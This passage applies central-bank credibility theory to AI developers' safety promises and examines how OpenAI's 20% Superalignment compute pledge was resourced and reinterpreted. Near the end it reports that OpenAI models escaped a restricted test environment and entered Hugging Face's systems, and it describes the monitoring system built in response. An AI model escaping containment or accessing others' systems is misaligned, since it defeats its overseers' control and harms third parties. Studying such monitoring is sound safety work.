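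Flood and Isard's original model did not account for this problem. They assumed that the bank would override its rule after any shock above a certain size, whether the shock called for more inflation or less. In *Monetary Policy Strategies*, a comment on their paper, Lohmann (1990) showed that this assumption contradicts the rest of the model, because a bank that wants more output than the economy naturally produces is readier to depart from its rule in the direction that raises output. In *Inflation Rules with Consistent Escape Clauses*, Alexius (1999) made the thresholds fit the bank's actual aims and found that the best ones are highly asymmetric, so the error makes a large practical difference.

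A promise can correct for the developer's bias if it carries different penalties for cutting safety work and for raising it. Suppose the promised share is 0.40, and outsiders want the developer to cut safety work only when the best share falls below 0.20 and to raise it whenever the best share exceeds 0.60, thresholds equally far from the promise. When the best share is 0.20, the developer wants 0.10, which is 0.30 below its promise, so the penalty for a cut has to be 0.09. When the best share is 0.60, it wants 0.50, which is only 0.10 above its promise, so the penalty for a rise should be no more than 0.01. The penalty for cutting safety work has to be much larger than the penalty for raising it just to make the developer respond equally to good and bad news about risk.

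Obstfeld's *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (1991) applies the same device to governments, with one cost for lowering the value of the currency and another for raising it. The best thresholds in his model are at different distances from zero, and a developer's could be too. The squared loss in the example treats too much safety work as just as bad as too little. If too little is worse, because it could lead to a catastrophe while too much only delays a product, the cost of making cuts should be even higher than 0.09.

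### Who collects the price

In the models, the penalty for breaking a rule is just a number, but in practice someone has to impose it. Lohmann argues that the audience that witnessed the promise does so. A man who asks a woman over dinner how she would feel about marrying him can later dispute what he meant, but a couple who exchange vows in a church in front of their relatives cannot. A government that devalues its currency may likewise lose votes, investment and the cooperation of other governments.

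Audiences differ in how much they can punish and how well they can judge. Voters can remove a government, but few will follow a technical explanation of why it had to break a promise. Lohmann's example is France, which had in effect tied the franc to the German mark. German reunification led Germany's central bank to set policy for domestic conditions that France did not share. France might have been justified in breaking the link, but Lohmann thinks French voters would not have accepted the explanation. Specialists are more forgiving but have less power to punish. The German central bank regularly missed its money supply targets and explained why to a small group of expert observers, and its reputation did not suffer.

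An AI developer has both kinds of audience. Customers and voters may see a headline about an abandoned safety promise and could hurt the company, but they would find it hard to judge whether a bottleneck in safety research was real. Researchers in the field could judge much better, but they have little power over the developer unless they work there or are considering it. Lohmann's ideal audience would punish unjustified departures and waive the penalty for justified ones. In the numerical example, waiving the penalty in the rare case would reduce the average loss from 0.0050 to 0.0010. A developer could also agree to an outside audit of its reasons instead of a fixed penalty.

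A developer could also give one person the power to refuse a cut. Lohmann proposed a similar arrangement for central banks in 1992. In her model, the government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does, but it can override or dismiss that person if it accepts a fixed penalty. The banker normally gets their way, but in an extreme shock they give way just enough that overriding them isn't worth the penalty. The government therefore never carries out its threat or incurs the penalty.

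Suppose the developer appoints a safety officer who always wants a share of 0.40, and the board can overrule the officer but incurs a penalty of 0.04 if it does. In the ordinary case the board wants 0.30, but overruling would gain it only 0.01, so the officer gets 0.40. In the rare case the board wants zero and would overrule the officer to get it. The officer therefore offers 0.20, the highest share the board will accept, since moving from 0.20 to zero would gain it exactly 0.04. This is 0.10 above the best share of 0.10, and the average loss is 0.0010. That is a fifth of the loss from the ordinary escape clause, because the developer never incurs the penalty.

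Governments have tried similar arrangements. Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, cite New Zealand, where the government can override the central bank in an economic crisis, and Britain, where the Treasury can instruct the Bank of England for a limited time in "extreme economic circumstances". They doubt that these clauses work as well as Lohmann's theory suggests. Her results depend on the government being able to choose exactly how much the central banker dislikes inflation and the penalty it would face for overriding that person. People will also disagree about what counts as extreme, so an opportunistic government can use the clause when times are merely difficult.

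Both objections apply to a developer. A board that appoints its own safety officer may prefer someone agreeable, and a promise that holds "unless circumstances change materially" would allow almost any cut. A developer that sets its own penalty can also waive it. Mihov and Sibert cite a similar criticism of schemes in which the government penalises the central bank for missing its target. The criticism is that these schemes merely pass the time inconsistency from the bank to the government, which is supposed to enforce the penalty. A penalty is more credible if someone other than the company imposes it, such as employees who would resign or a customer whose contract lets it leave.

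Mihov and Sibert's own proposal has no penalty. They model a committee of two members who serve overlapping terms. Some members always vote for zero inflation, while others would use surprise inflation to raise output. The public can't tell in advance which kind a new member is, so even one who would use surprise inflation may vote for zero inflation at first to build a reputation, unless there is a large economic shock. The committee therefore tends to keep inflation low in normal times and to respond when shocks are large. The arrangement depends on the central bank being independent of the government and its members voting publicly. A company board that answers to shareholders and meets in private has neither feature.

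### When the clause causes the crisis

Obstfeld's more basic objection is that an escape clause can produce the crisis that triggers it. He considers a government that has fixed its exchange rate but can devalue its currency if it accepts the political damage. Employers and workers agree on wages before they know whether it will devalue. If they expect the government to keep the rate fixed, they agree on moderate wages, employment stays high and the government has little reason to devalue. If they expect a devaluation, workers demand higher wages to make up for the price rises it would bring. Firms employ fewer people at those wages under the existing exchange rate, and the government devalues to reduce unemployment. Either expectation can prove correct, even when the shocks and the political damage from devaluing are the same.

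One of Obstfeld's numerical cases shows how much this can matter. He measures the loss from a policy by how much larger the economy's shocks would have to be to do equal damage to a government that could fully bind itself.

| Outcome | Expected fall in the currency per period | Increase in the size of shocks that would do equal damage |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed exchange rate with no escape clause | 0% | 100% |
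| Escape clause, government expected to hold firm in most circumstances | 0.39% | 87% |
| Escape clause, devaluation expected in most circumstances | 3.0% | 240% |
| Escape clause, devaluation expected almost always | 4.4% | 329% |

The escape clause ranges from slightly better than a permanently fixed rate to almost as bad as having no rule at all, which scores 336%. Obstfeld finds only one possible outcome when the temptation is small and the government is fairly unwilling to accept inflation for the sake of jobs. In harder cases, the correct penalty for devaluing is necessary for the good outcome but does not guarantee it. Workers' fears of devaluation can keep wages and unemployment too high even in years when the government does not devalue. Obstfeld thought this probably described Italy, where unemployment in 1989 was 12%, compared with a European Community average of 9.6%.

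By analogy, the same thing could happen to a safety promise, though Obstfeld's model provides no evidence about AI companies. Suppose rivals expect a developer to abandon its promised safety share and put more people on capabilities work, so they speed up their own work to avoid falling behind. Keeping the promise would then put the developer at a greater disadvantage, and it might break the promise and cite the faster competition as its reason. The competition would be real, but it would partly result from the rivals' belief that the developer would break its promise.

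The numerical example can show this if we also assume that the developer's temptation depends on what its rivals expect. Suppose the temptation is 0.10 if rivals expect the developer to keep its promise in the ordinary case, and 0.25 if they expect it to defect and so race ahead themselves. Breaking the promise carries a penalty of 0.04. With trusting rivals, the developer would gain only 0.01 by defecting, so it keeps its promise. With suspicious rivals, it would gain 0.0625, so it defects. The rivals' expectations prove correct in both cases. The average loss is 0.0050 with trusting rivals and about 0.097 with suspicious ones, but 0.0081 in either case with an unbreakable promise. On these figures, the unbreakable promise is better if the chance of suspicious rivals is more than about 3%.

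Raising the cost of defection above 0.0625 would remove the bad outcome, because the developer would then keep its promise in the ordinary case even if its rivals raced. But above about 0.071, the breakable promise loses its advantage over the rigid one. The range of acceptable costs therefore shrinks from 0.01–0.16 to about 0.0625–0.071, which is too narrow for anyone to hit reliably. Making the cost a payment that funds useful work would restore the upper end of the range. Obstfeld suggests that a government facing a substantial risk of the bad outcome might do best to fix its exchange rate irrevocably, perhaps by making devaluation prohibitively costly.

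The analogy is weaker if rivals would race at full speed whatever they believed about the developer, because their expectations would then not affect how hard the promise is to keep. Rivals might also slow down if they thought a careless developer could cause an accident that harmed them all. But recruits' expectations could make the promise harder to keep even without a race. If safety researchers expect a developer to dissolve their team within two years, many will take jobs elsewhere. The developer then won't be able to fill its safety posts, and will have a real bottleneck to cite when it cuts its safety share.

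## What can outsiders infer when a promise is dropped?

When an AI developer cuts back a safety commitment, outsiders see the change and the company's explanation, but not the test results or the board's discussions. A country's lenders, by contrast, can see when it has had a bad year. Central banks also act on information that the public lacks, and economists have studied how this affects the public's ability to hold them to a rule.

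### How a private forecast can hide cheating

Canzoneri (1985), in *Monetary policy games and the role of private information*, modelled a central bank whose best policy depends on a forecast only the bank can see. Oh and Garfinkel (1990), in *Strategic Considerations in Monetary Policy with Private Information*, worked through a slight variant of his model. A few invented numbers make it concrete.

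The bank wants inflation of 2%. The amount of money people want to hold varies, and extra money does not push up prices if people hold it. The best rule is therefore to let the money supply grow by 2% plus the rise in demand for money that the bank forecasts. Suppose it forecasts a rise of 1%, so the money supply should grow by 3%. But the bank would also like some surprise inflation to raise output, so it announces a forecast of 2% and lets the money supply grow by 4%. Demand then rises by 1%, inflation comes out at 3%, and the bank says its forecast was wrong.

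A bank that had honestly forecast 2% would have left the same record. The public can check that money growth matched the announced forecast, but not that the bank believed the forecast. A law imposing the rule would not help, because the bank could obey it and still misstate the forecast. Workers understand this and demand higher wages whatever the bank announces, so even an honest bank suffers from their suspicion. According to *The Veil of Discretion* (Clement, 2004), Canzoneri thought reputation or legislation could solve the problem fairly simply if the bank and the public had the same information.

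A developer that ties its safety share to its own estimate of the danger can misstate that estimate, just as a central bank can misstate its forecast of how much money people will want to hold. The developer's estimate is harder for outsiders to check. The public learns afterwards how much money people wanted to hold, but outsiders may never learn how dangerous a model was, because a year without an accident could mean that the model was safe or that the developer was lucky.

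Oh and Garfinkel show that a bank can sometimes be believed if it speaks vaguely. Suppose a developer knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely, and wants outsiders to think the danger is 10 points lower than it is. Nobody will believe an exact figure, since the developer would understate it. But outsiders can believe the developer when it says only "low" or "high", if they take "low" to mean 0 to 70 and "high" to mean 70 to 100. A developer at 80 wants outsiders to believe 70, so it will say "high", because the middle of the high range, 85, is closer to 70 than the middle of the low range, 35. The reassuring statement covers a much wider range than the alarming one, so outsiders learn less from it. In Oh and Garfinkel's model, even vague announcements are credible only if a rule already constrains the bank.

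Outsiders can also investigate for themselves. *Asymmetric Information and the Role of Fed Watching* (Balke and Haslag, 1989) models a public that spends resources on studying the central bank. Better watching reduces what the bank gains from surprises, and beyond a certain point the bank is better off binding itself to a rule. But the bank can respond with more secrecy, so that watching takes more resources. *Reputational Constraints on Monetary Policy* (Rogoff, 1986) describes a related argument by Alex Cukierman and Allan Meltzer that a central bank may deliberately choose imprecise methods of controlling money to mask its intentions. A developer that never defines "safety work" also makes its intentions harder to discern, whether or not it means to.

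### How much freedom to allow

If outsiders can't verify the developer's reasons for departing from its promise, they can instead limit how far it may depart. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2004), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, ask how much freedom a central bank should have to act on private information. They find that, under fairly general conditions, society should set a cap on inflation. The bank may choose any rate up to the cap but may not exceed it, whatever it claims to know. The stronger the temptation to create surprise inflation, the lower the cap should be. If the temptation is strong enough, the cap always binds and the bank has no discretion.

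For a developer, the equivalent is a minimum safety share. Suppose the best share is equally likely to lie anywhere between 20% and 60%, and only the developer knows where. Commercial pressure makes it want a fixed number of percentage points less than the best share. If outsiders measure the loss by the squared distance from the best share, as in the earlier examples, the best minimum is as follows:

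| Temptation (percentage points) | Best minimum share | Chance that the developer wants more than the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 100% |
| 5 | 25% | 75% |
| 10 | 30% | 50% |
| 15 | 35% | 25% |
| 20 or more | 40% | 0% |

At a temptation of 10 points, the average squared error is lower with the minimum (67) than if the developer can do as it likes (100) or must always deliver 40% (133). At 20 points, the developer would never want to deliver more than 40%, so it always delivers the minimum and its private information has no effect. If the best share could only lie between 35% and 45%, a temptation of five points would be enough to remove all discretion, because the developer would know little that outsiders did not.

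Clement reports that Kehoe thinks most economists would deny that the US Federal Reserve has much private information, in which case it should follow a rule. AI developers more clearly have private information, since they can test a model for months before anyone else has access to it. That strengthens the case for allowing them some freedom, but they are also under strong commercial pressure, and nobody has measured the private information or the pressure well enough to calculate a minimum. The economic model also assumes that, apart from its time inconsistency, the bank wants what society wants, while a developer also has shareholders, whose interests may differ from society's.

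Athey and colleagues note that the cap can vary with public information. If anyone could see that a developer's testing facility was full, the minimum could fall without anyone having to take the developer's word. They also discuss a study by Christopher Sleet in which the public later receives an imperfect signal of what the bank knew. If the signal is precise enough, how the bank is treated should depend on the signal. If it is too noisy, the bank should not act on its private information at all. Whether outsiders should let a developer explain its cuts therefore depends partly on how good their own evidence about those cuts is.

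### Signs that outsiders can observe

Commercial pressure tends to peak at particular moments, such as a product launch or a funding round. Evidence that a danger has shrunk is less likely to cluster at those moments, so dropping a promise then is some evidence of reneging. So is dropping a promise just before it takes effect. If a promise applies once AI does half of a developer's research, and the developer withdraws it when the figure reaches 48%, the developer has waited until the burden of keeping it was clear and imminent. But timing can mislead, because developers run many of their safety tests shortly before a launch and honest findings will cluster there too. Outsiders should therefore also ask when the developer obtained the evidence it cites.

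Early notice counts in the developer's favour. In the first section's payoff example, a developer that delivers 30% gets 400 if outsiders still expect 40%, but only 300 if they know it will deliver 30%. A developer that is giving in to temptation therefore has a reason to keep quiet until recruits have signed and legislators have turned to other issues. A developer with good evidence for the change also loses this advantage by speaking early, but it can hope that people who examine the evidence will keep trusting it. Lack of notice is less suspicious when the reason for the change arose suddenly, as when a testing facility fails.

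The size and duration of a cut should match the reason for it. A developer that cites a bottleneck should be able to name the event that will restore the old share, such as the opening of a second testing facility. Commercial pressure has no such limit, so a reneging developer will tend to cut more than its evidence supports and set no date for reversing the cut. But a permanent cut is not suspicious in itself if the developer has found that the danger was never as large as it feared.

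Outsiders can also check whether the developer's explanation fits its other decisions. Suppose it cuts its work on hacking risks, saying that its models are poor at helping hackers. If it believes this, it has little reason to keep restricting customers' access to the models' hacking abilities or urging governments to prepare for AI-driven attacks. A developer that does not believe its own explanation would have to take real risks to act consistently with it, by opening its models to misuse or by playing down the danger in a document where a false statement carries legal penalties. Some inconsistency is innocent, since different departments of a large company can hold different views.

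Employees know much that outsiders do not, and those who object in public may lose their jobs or their shares. Their dissent is therefore evidence of reneging, but people resign for many reasons, and safety researchers have an interest in defending their own team's budget. An objection is more persuasive when it comes from someone who benefits from the cut, such as a capabilities researcher whose team is about to grow. Silence is weak evidence that a cut was justified, because employees who hold valuable shares or have signed confidentiality agreements may keep quiet whatever they think.

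Outsiders can also look at what the developer gives up in exchange. If a developer cites a bottleneck and then puts all the freed computing power into its next model, it gets what a developer tempted to renege would want. If it instead lends that computing power to outside safety researchers, or delays the model until the bottleneck clears, it gives up most of what it could have gained by reneging.

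### Combining the signs

Outsiders can use Bayes' rule to combine conflicting signs. Suppose that in 200 hypothetical cases where a developer cut its safety share, 100 cuts were opportunistic and 100 were justified, so the odds are even before anyone looks at the details.

| | Reneging | Justified revision |
|---|---|---|
| All cuts | 100 | 100 |
| Cut came just before a launch | 50 | 20 |
| Developer gave detailed advance notice | 20 | 60 |
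| Both, if the two signs are independent | 10 | 12 |

A cut just before a launch is 2.5 times as likely under reneging as under justified revision, while detailed notice is three times as likely under justified revision. If we start from even odds and a developer cut its share just before a launch but had given detailed notice, the odds of reneging are 1 × 2.5 ÷ 3, or about 0.83 to 1. That is a probability of about 45%, which matches the last row of the table, where 10 of the 22 cases with both signs are reneging. The two signs nearly cancel out, so the probability stays close to the initial 50%.

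The starting odds therefore matter a great deal. Two people could reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree widely: someone who began by thinking that 20% of such cuts are opportunistic would end at 17%, and someone who began at 80% would end at 77%. Rogoff makes a similar criticism of some models of central bank reputation, which have to assume what the public believes at the outset, though it is unclear where those beliefs come from.

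The calculation also assumes that the signs are independent within each group, so that a reneging developer is equally likely to give notice whether or not a launch is close. But a developer that cuts its safety share just before a launch may know how bad this looks and so prepare a detailed notice. If all 20 of the reneging developers that gave notice did so before a launch, then 20 of the 32 cases with both signs are reneging, and the probability is 63%. If developers that renege before a launch instead act in a hurry, and only two of the 50 give notice, the probability falls to 14%. The separate totals for each sign are the same in all these versions, and other patterns of overlap could produce any answer from 0% to 100%.

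A more common mistake is to count one sign twice. Suppose the developer was also about to raise money, and an outsider treats this as a separate sign, 2.5 times as likely under reneging as under justified revision. The probability of reneging rises from 45% to 68%. But if the developer always raises money around its launches, the funding round adds no new evidence and the probability should stay at 45%. Critics who list five suspicious facts about a revision may have found only one or two independent signs.

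### Whether revisions mostly weaken promises

A developer's past revisions can help set the starting odds. If the developer promises the safety share that it expects, on average, to turn out best, new evidence should sometimes call for more safety work and sometimes for less, and nobody should be able to predict which. Likewise, in Oh and Garfinkel's model, an honest bank's forecast errors average zero. The public cannot tell whether a particular error was honest, but a long run of errors that all raise inflation would be hard to explain by chance.

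Suppose a developer has revised its promises 20 times and 16 of the revisions were cuts. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, 16 or more cuts would happen less than 1% of the time. The pattern could be explained by temptation, or by first promises that were too high because the developer was too optimistic or wanted to impress people. Famous promises would probably include overestimates even if every developer were honest, because outsiders pay most attention to the boldest promises, and the boldest of many honest guesses is likely to be too high.

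If temptation explains why the record has 16 cuts and only four increases, any one cut has a 75% chance of being opportunistic before anyone looks at its details. This is because the four increases suggest that honest responses to evidence would also have produced about four cuts, which leaves 12 of the 16 unexplained. With a launch approaching and detailed notice given, the chance would be 71% instead of 45%. These figures may be too high, because a tempted developer also avoids increases that it ought to make. The evidence would then have justified more than four increases, and so more than four cuts.

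The direction of a single revision doesn't show whether it was justified or opportunistic. Outsiders ask whether a developer has reneged only when it has weakened a promise, and justified cuts weaken promises too. Counting revisions can also mislead, because one increase of 18 percentage points cancels out nine cuts of two points each. If one discovery led the developer to make eight of those cuts, the eight are only one piece of evidence. A count of revisions to old promises also misses new promises, which may strengthen the developer's safety work.

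Later events can help outsiders tell whether a developer gave in to temptation or promised too much at the start. A developer that was too optimistic should cut its promises as it learns, whatever its rivals are doing, and stop once they are realistic. A developer under commercial pressure will tend to cut when launches and funding rounds approach, and has no reason to stop. The difference may take years to see, but outsiders can meanwhile discount new promises without knowing the cause. If a developer has usually delivered three-quarters of what it promised, a recruit should read a promise of 40% as 30%. Workers in Oh and Garfinkel's model similarly build the inflation they expect into their wage demands. Discounting is unfair to a developer that has reformed, and it gives developers that expect it a reason to exaggerate.

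### Signs that are cheap to fake

Once outsiders treat detailed notice as a sign of honesty, a reneging developer can ask its staff to write one. If 60% of reneging developers in the example gave notice instead of 20%, notice would be equally common in both groups and would no longer help to distinguish them. The probability that a cut made just before a launch was reneging would then be 71%, with or without notice.

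Central bankers who are tempted to inflate can also build a misleadingly good record, as some of Mihov and Sibert's committee members do by voting for zero inflation at first. In Rogoff's model, policymakers who break a commitment not to inflate face a one-off penalty, which varies between them and which the public cannot see. Those with the smallest penalties inflate first, while others wait and may inflate later. We can therefore infer from a good early record only that a policymaker is not among the least committed. Similarly, a developer that keeps its promised safety share through two quiet years has shown little about what it will do in a race.

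A sign remains informative if it is harder for a reneging developer to fake than for an honest one to produce. Rogoff cites work by John Vickers in which a policymaker who dislikes inflation proves it by temporarily pushing prices down, which one eager for higher output may be unwilling to do. A developer can easily share the underlying test results if they support cutting the commitment, but sharing them is awkward if they don't. Announcing a cut six months ahead gives researchers time to leave and legislators time to act, whereas announcing it on the day carries almost no risk for the developer, however long the document is. Delaying the product that would have benefited from the cut is the hardest sign to fake, because the developer gives up what it would have reneged to get.

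### The cost of misjudging

Outsiders who cannot be sure why a developer dropped a promise will sometimes punish an honest developer and sometimes excuse one that has reneged. Canzoneri's solution for central banks, as Rogoff explains it, tolerates the first error to prevent the second. The public expects low inflation until actual inflation exceeds a threshold, and then expects high inflation for one period, whatever the cause. With the right threshold, the bank never cheats. But forecasting errors still sometimes push inflation above the threshold, and the public then punishes a bank it knows to be honest.

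The payoffs from the first section show how much harm this could do. Suppose a justified cut comes along one year in ten, and outsiders withdraw their trust after any cut because they can't see why it was made. Reneging gains the developer 50 but raises its chance of losing trust from 10% to 100%. If it loses trust for one year, it loses at most 50, so the expected penalty is at most 45. That is less than the gain, so it reneges. Losing trust for two years is enough to deter it, unless it cares little about the future. An honest developer would then be trusted for about ten years between justified cuts and distrusted for two years after each one, so it would be punished about a sixth of the time for reneging it had not done.

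Rogoff doubts that the public would behave like this. Outsiders have a time inconsistency problem of their own, because they will want to forgive a cut they think was honest, and the threat stops working if developers expect forgiveness.

Punishing honest revisions also teaches developers to expect a scandal whenever they lower a number they promised. They will then make smaller or vaguer promises, and may keep some only for show. They will also be slower to publish evidence that a promise was a mistake, including evidence that other developers could use. If outsiders instead excuse every revision that comes with a plausible explanation, developers learn that such an explanation is enough, people stop relying on their promises, and a developer that sincerely wants to commit itself gains nothing by saying so.

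How sure an outsider needs to be before acting depends on which error would be worse. At a 45% chance of reneging, an outsider should treat the cut as reneging only if wrongly excusing it would be more than 1.2 times as bad as wrongly condemning it. A legislator who shelved a bill because of the promise might consider wrongly excusing the cut twice as bad, since a bill can take years to revive, and should act once the chance of reneging exceeds one in three. A customer who would have to rebuild its software around another company's model might consider it half as bad, and should wait until the chance exceeds two in three. Outsiders can also choose a milder response than condemnation. Kehoe would have the Federal Reserve explain itself to Congress in detail whenever it missed a target by more than a set amount. Similarly, a legislator who puts the chance of reneging at 45% could reopen the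 bill for hearings and ask the developer for its test results before deciding whether to pass it.

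## What happened to OpenAI's 20% compute promise?

OpenAI's July 2023 pledge is the closest real case to the promised safety share in the examples above. In a blog post, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to making superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, follow human intentions. Compute is computing power, mostly time on specialised chips. OpenAI also founded a Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment.

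By the following May, both men had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team. People familiar with the team's work told a reporter that it had never received anything close to 20%. That summer OpenAI said it was still keeping its promise. The promise was worded loosely enough that both statements could be true.

### What the wording left open

OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023. It didn't publish that amount, or say whether "secured" included chips it had ordered but not yet received. It said it would provide the compute over four years but gave no schedule. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune article based on about half a dozen unnamed sources, Kahn (2024) reported that the team didn't know the schedule either. One source said nobody had told the team whether to expect 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year for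 three years and most of the total in the fourth.

These readings differ greatly. Suppose, with invented figures, that the computers OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and that its total capacity doubled every year after that.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of all compute over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the July 2023 capacity every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5.3% |
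| 5% of the July 2023 capacity every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.3% |
| 1% for three years, then the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 1.3% |
| 20% of everything OpenAI has | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 20% |

The last reading would give safety research 15 times as much as the second or third. It is close to how some readers understood the pledge, though it isn't what OpenAI wrote. *AISN #14*, a newsletter from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, described a team "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". The South China Morning Post left out the words "to date", so its readers could easily have thought the pledge covered later purchases too. The second and third readings each total only 20 units over the four years, which all of OpenAI's computers together could deliver in about nine days of the fourth year.

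Giving the team most of its compute late would have made some sense, because the team planned first to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then to run it on vast amounts of compute. But OpenAI would have needed to tell the team the schedule so that it could plan its experiments.

OpenAI was also unclear about who would get the compute. It called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute. It named nobody to check compute use and promised no reports on it. The omission is odd because OpenAI did set an outside standard for the research, writing in a footnote that solving the problem would include convincing the machine learning and safety community that it had been solved.

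### What the team received

According to Kahn's sources, the team received far less computing power than OpenAI had promised, and got it through the company's ordinary budget, which was reassessed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budget meetings could ask for "flex" compute, but the sources said senior executives routinely turned down the team's requests. The team did publish experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

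Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever announced his own departure. In *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, Goldman and Kahn (2024) quote his explanation that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He wrote that he had for quite some time disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities. Kahn reports that he also said his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sutskever was much warmer in his farewell message, saying he was confident that OpenAI would build AI that was safe and beneficial.

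OpenAI then told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was reassigning them within the company. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, relays the company's account that it had folded them into its broader research arm. Closing a team doesn't break a promise about compute, since the same people could do the same research elsewhere. But it makes the promise harder to check, because the work no longer has its own budget.

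Kahn's account is good evidence that the team was short of computing power. Several people described the same refusals, and Leike confirmed the shortage under his own name. But the article contains no figure for the team's compute, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. The sources also described one team's budget, while the pledge covered a research problem that several teams might have worked on. If the schedule put most of the compute in the fourth year, a team with 1% in its first year would have been on track.

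Later testimony supports the claim that OpenAI closed safety teams but adds little about how much compute those teams had. In May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, former employee Rosie Campbell told the court that she had left after the company disbanded two safety teams, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*. She also said that OpenAI's mission would be difficult to achieve without that kind of work, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The same article says she learned only at the end of 2024 that the Superalignment team would close, whereas Kahn and his colleague reported the closure in May 2024. The May 2024 reports are more reliable on the date because they were published as the closure happened.

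### How OpenAI later described the pledge

On 21 May 2024, the day Kahn's article appeared, OpenAI (2024) published a safety update. OpenAI said that safety work "has always happened across OpenAI" and that its investment in this work would only increase. The update listed ten safety practices, from testing models before release to protecting children and elections, but did not mention the 20% pledge.

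Two months later, five US senators (2024) asked Altman, the company's chief executive, whether OpenAI would keep its promise. If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage of its computing resources went to safety research. But they described the promise as 20% of OpenAI's computing resources for "research on AI safety", leaving out that the 20% applied only to resources secured by July 2023 and was only for research on superintelligence. This made it easier for OpenAI to give a broad answer.

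Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), he said OpenAI was still keeping its promise to put 20% of its computing resources into safety-related research over several years. Kwon still measured the 20% against the computing resources OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but wrote that the company had always meant the commitment to cover safety efforts throughout the company, not just one team. Altman went further the next day. In a post quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*, he promised at least 20% of "the computing resources" to safety efforts "across the entire company", and presented this as what OpenAI had said the previous July.

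The original wording supports part of this reading. OpenAI said from the start that many teams would contribute, so it never promised the whole 20% to the Superalignment team. Critics who treat the team's budget as the whole pledge overlook that statement.

The other part doesn't fit, because OpenAI had promised the compute for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", which is narrower than safety. In the same post, it said the new team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make ChatGPT safer and to limit misuse, disinformation and bias. Under the 2024 reading, those existing efforts could count towards the 20%. If they already used 15 of the 100 units in the invented example, OpenAI would have to add only five units a year for superintelligence research instead of 20.

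A broad definition of safety could even include much of OpenAI's ordinary capabilities research. In its May update, OpenAI attributed improvements in the safety of its models partly to "building smarter models", which make fewer factual errors. It didn't say that it counted such work towards the pledge, but if it did, the pledge would hardly constrain the company.

OpenAI departed from its promise by reinterpreting it, and that has to pass the advance-endorsement test like any other departure. To pass, OpenAI would have had to be willing to announce in July 2023 that the 20% included safety work it was already doing. That seems unlikely, because it was trying to persuade leading researchers to change fields for a new problem, partly by promising new resources. Evidence that work on current models was the best way to prepare for superintelligence could have justified the change, but Kwon and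 Altman denied that there had been one.

A different 20% figure, for the compute used by new monitoring, has since appeared in OpenAI's safety work and could easily be mistaken for the old one. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI models escaped their restricted environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI code. OpenAI expanded its monitoring in response. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* explains that the system covers training and tests in which the company's most capable models can use tools, and every run of a model called Astra. It examines the models' written reasoning and internal activity, and passes anything suspicious to an automated investigator that can alert staff. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and a run stops if staff can't clear the warning in that time.

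OpenAI says monitoring uses compute equal to "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored". If the monitored work used a tenth of OpenAI's compute, monitoring would add only 2% to the total. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the real proportion. The monitoring is a real expense, which the company says it won't pass on to customers. But it does not fulfil the pledge, because it supervises today's models, while the pledge was for research into controlling much more capable ones, and because the two percentages are measured against different totals.

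### Reneging or a badly specified promise?

The lack of notice counts against OpenAI. Outsiders learned of the shortage from a departing leader and from anonymous sources. If OpenAI had always intended to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, it would have had no change to announce, but it could have described that schedule when the senators asked what steps it was taking. Even if OpenAI wanted to hide its total computing power from rivals, it could have given the schedule in percentages.

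The timing is harder to interpret because Kahn's sources disagree about it. Five said the team's access to compute worsened after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, with Sutskever's vote, then reinstated him after a staff revolt. Another said the problems had existed from the beginning. If the five are right, the team lost access to compute when Sutskever lost influence, which has nothing to do with evidence about risk or difficulty. If the other source is right, OpenAI probably never budgeted for the compute it had promised, which would suggest carelessness or insincerity at the outset more than giving in to temptation later. OpenAI closed the team in the same week as a prominent demonstration of a new model, GPT-4o, but the resignations of the team's leaders explain the date at least as well.

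What OpenAI said at the time doesn't fit any of the acceptable grounds for a cut. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that safety work had to keep growing to match the stakes of each new model, so they evidently didn't think the danger had shrunk. It's also implausible that a bottleneck left compute idle, because the team kept asking for more than it got. Executives might have thought the team's proposals were poor, and Altman and Brockman did favour testing models under development over theoretical work on future ones, as Kahn describes. That preference could have justified moving resources between kinds of safety research, but they didn't offer it as a reason for giving the team less than it expected.

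Leike's criticism deserves more weight than an ordinary complaint from a departing manager, because under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, staff who criticised the company could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced the clause and was removing it. But Leike was also defending his own team's budget. Kahn's sources may have shared that interest, and accounts from several people close to one team aren't independent. An account from someone who stood to gain from the refusals would be more persuasive, but readers can't tell whether any of the sources did.

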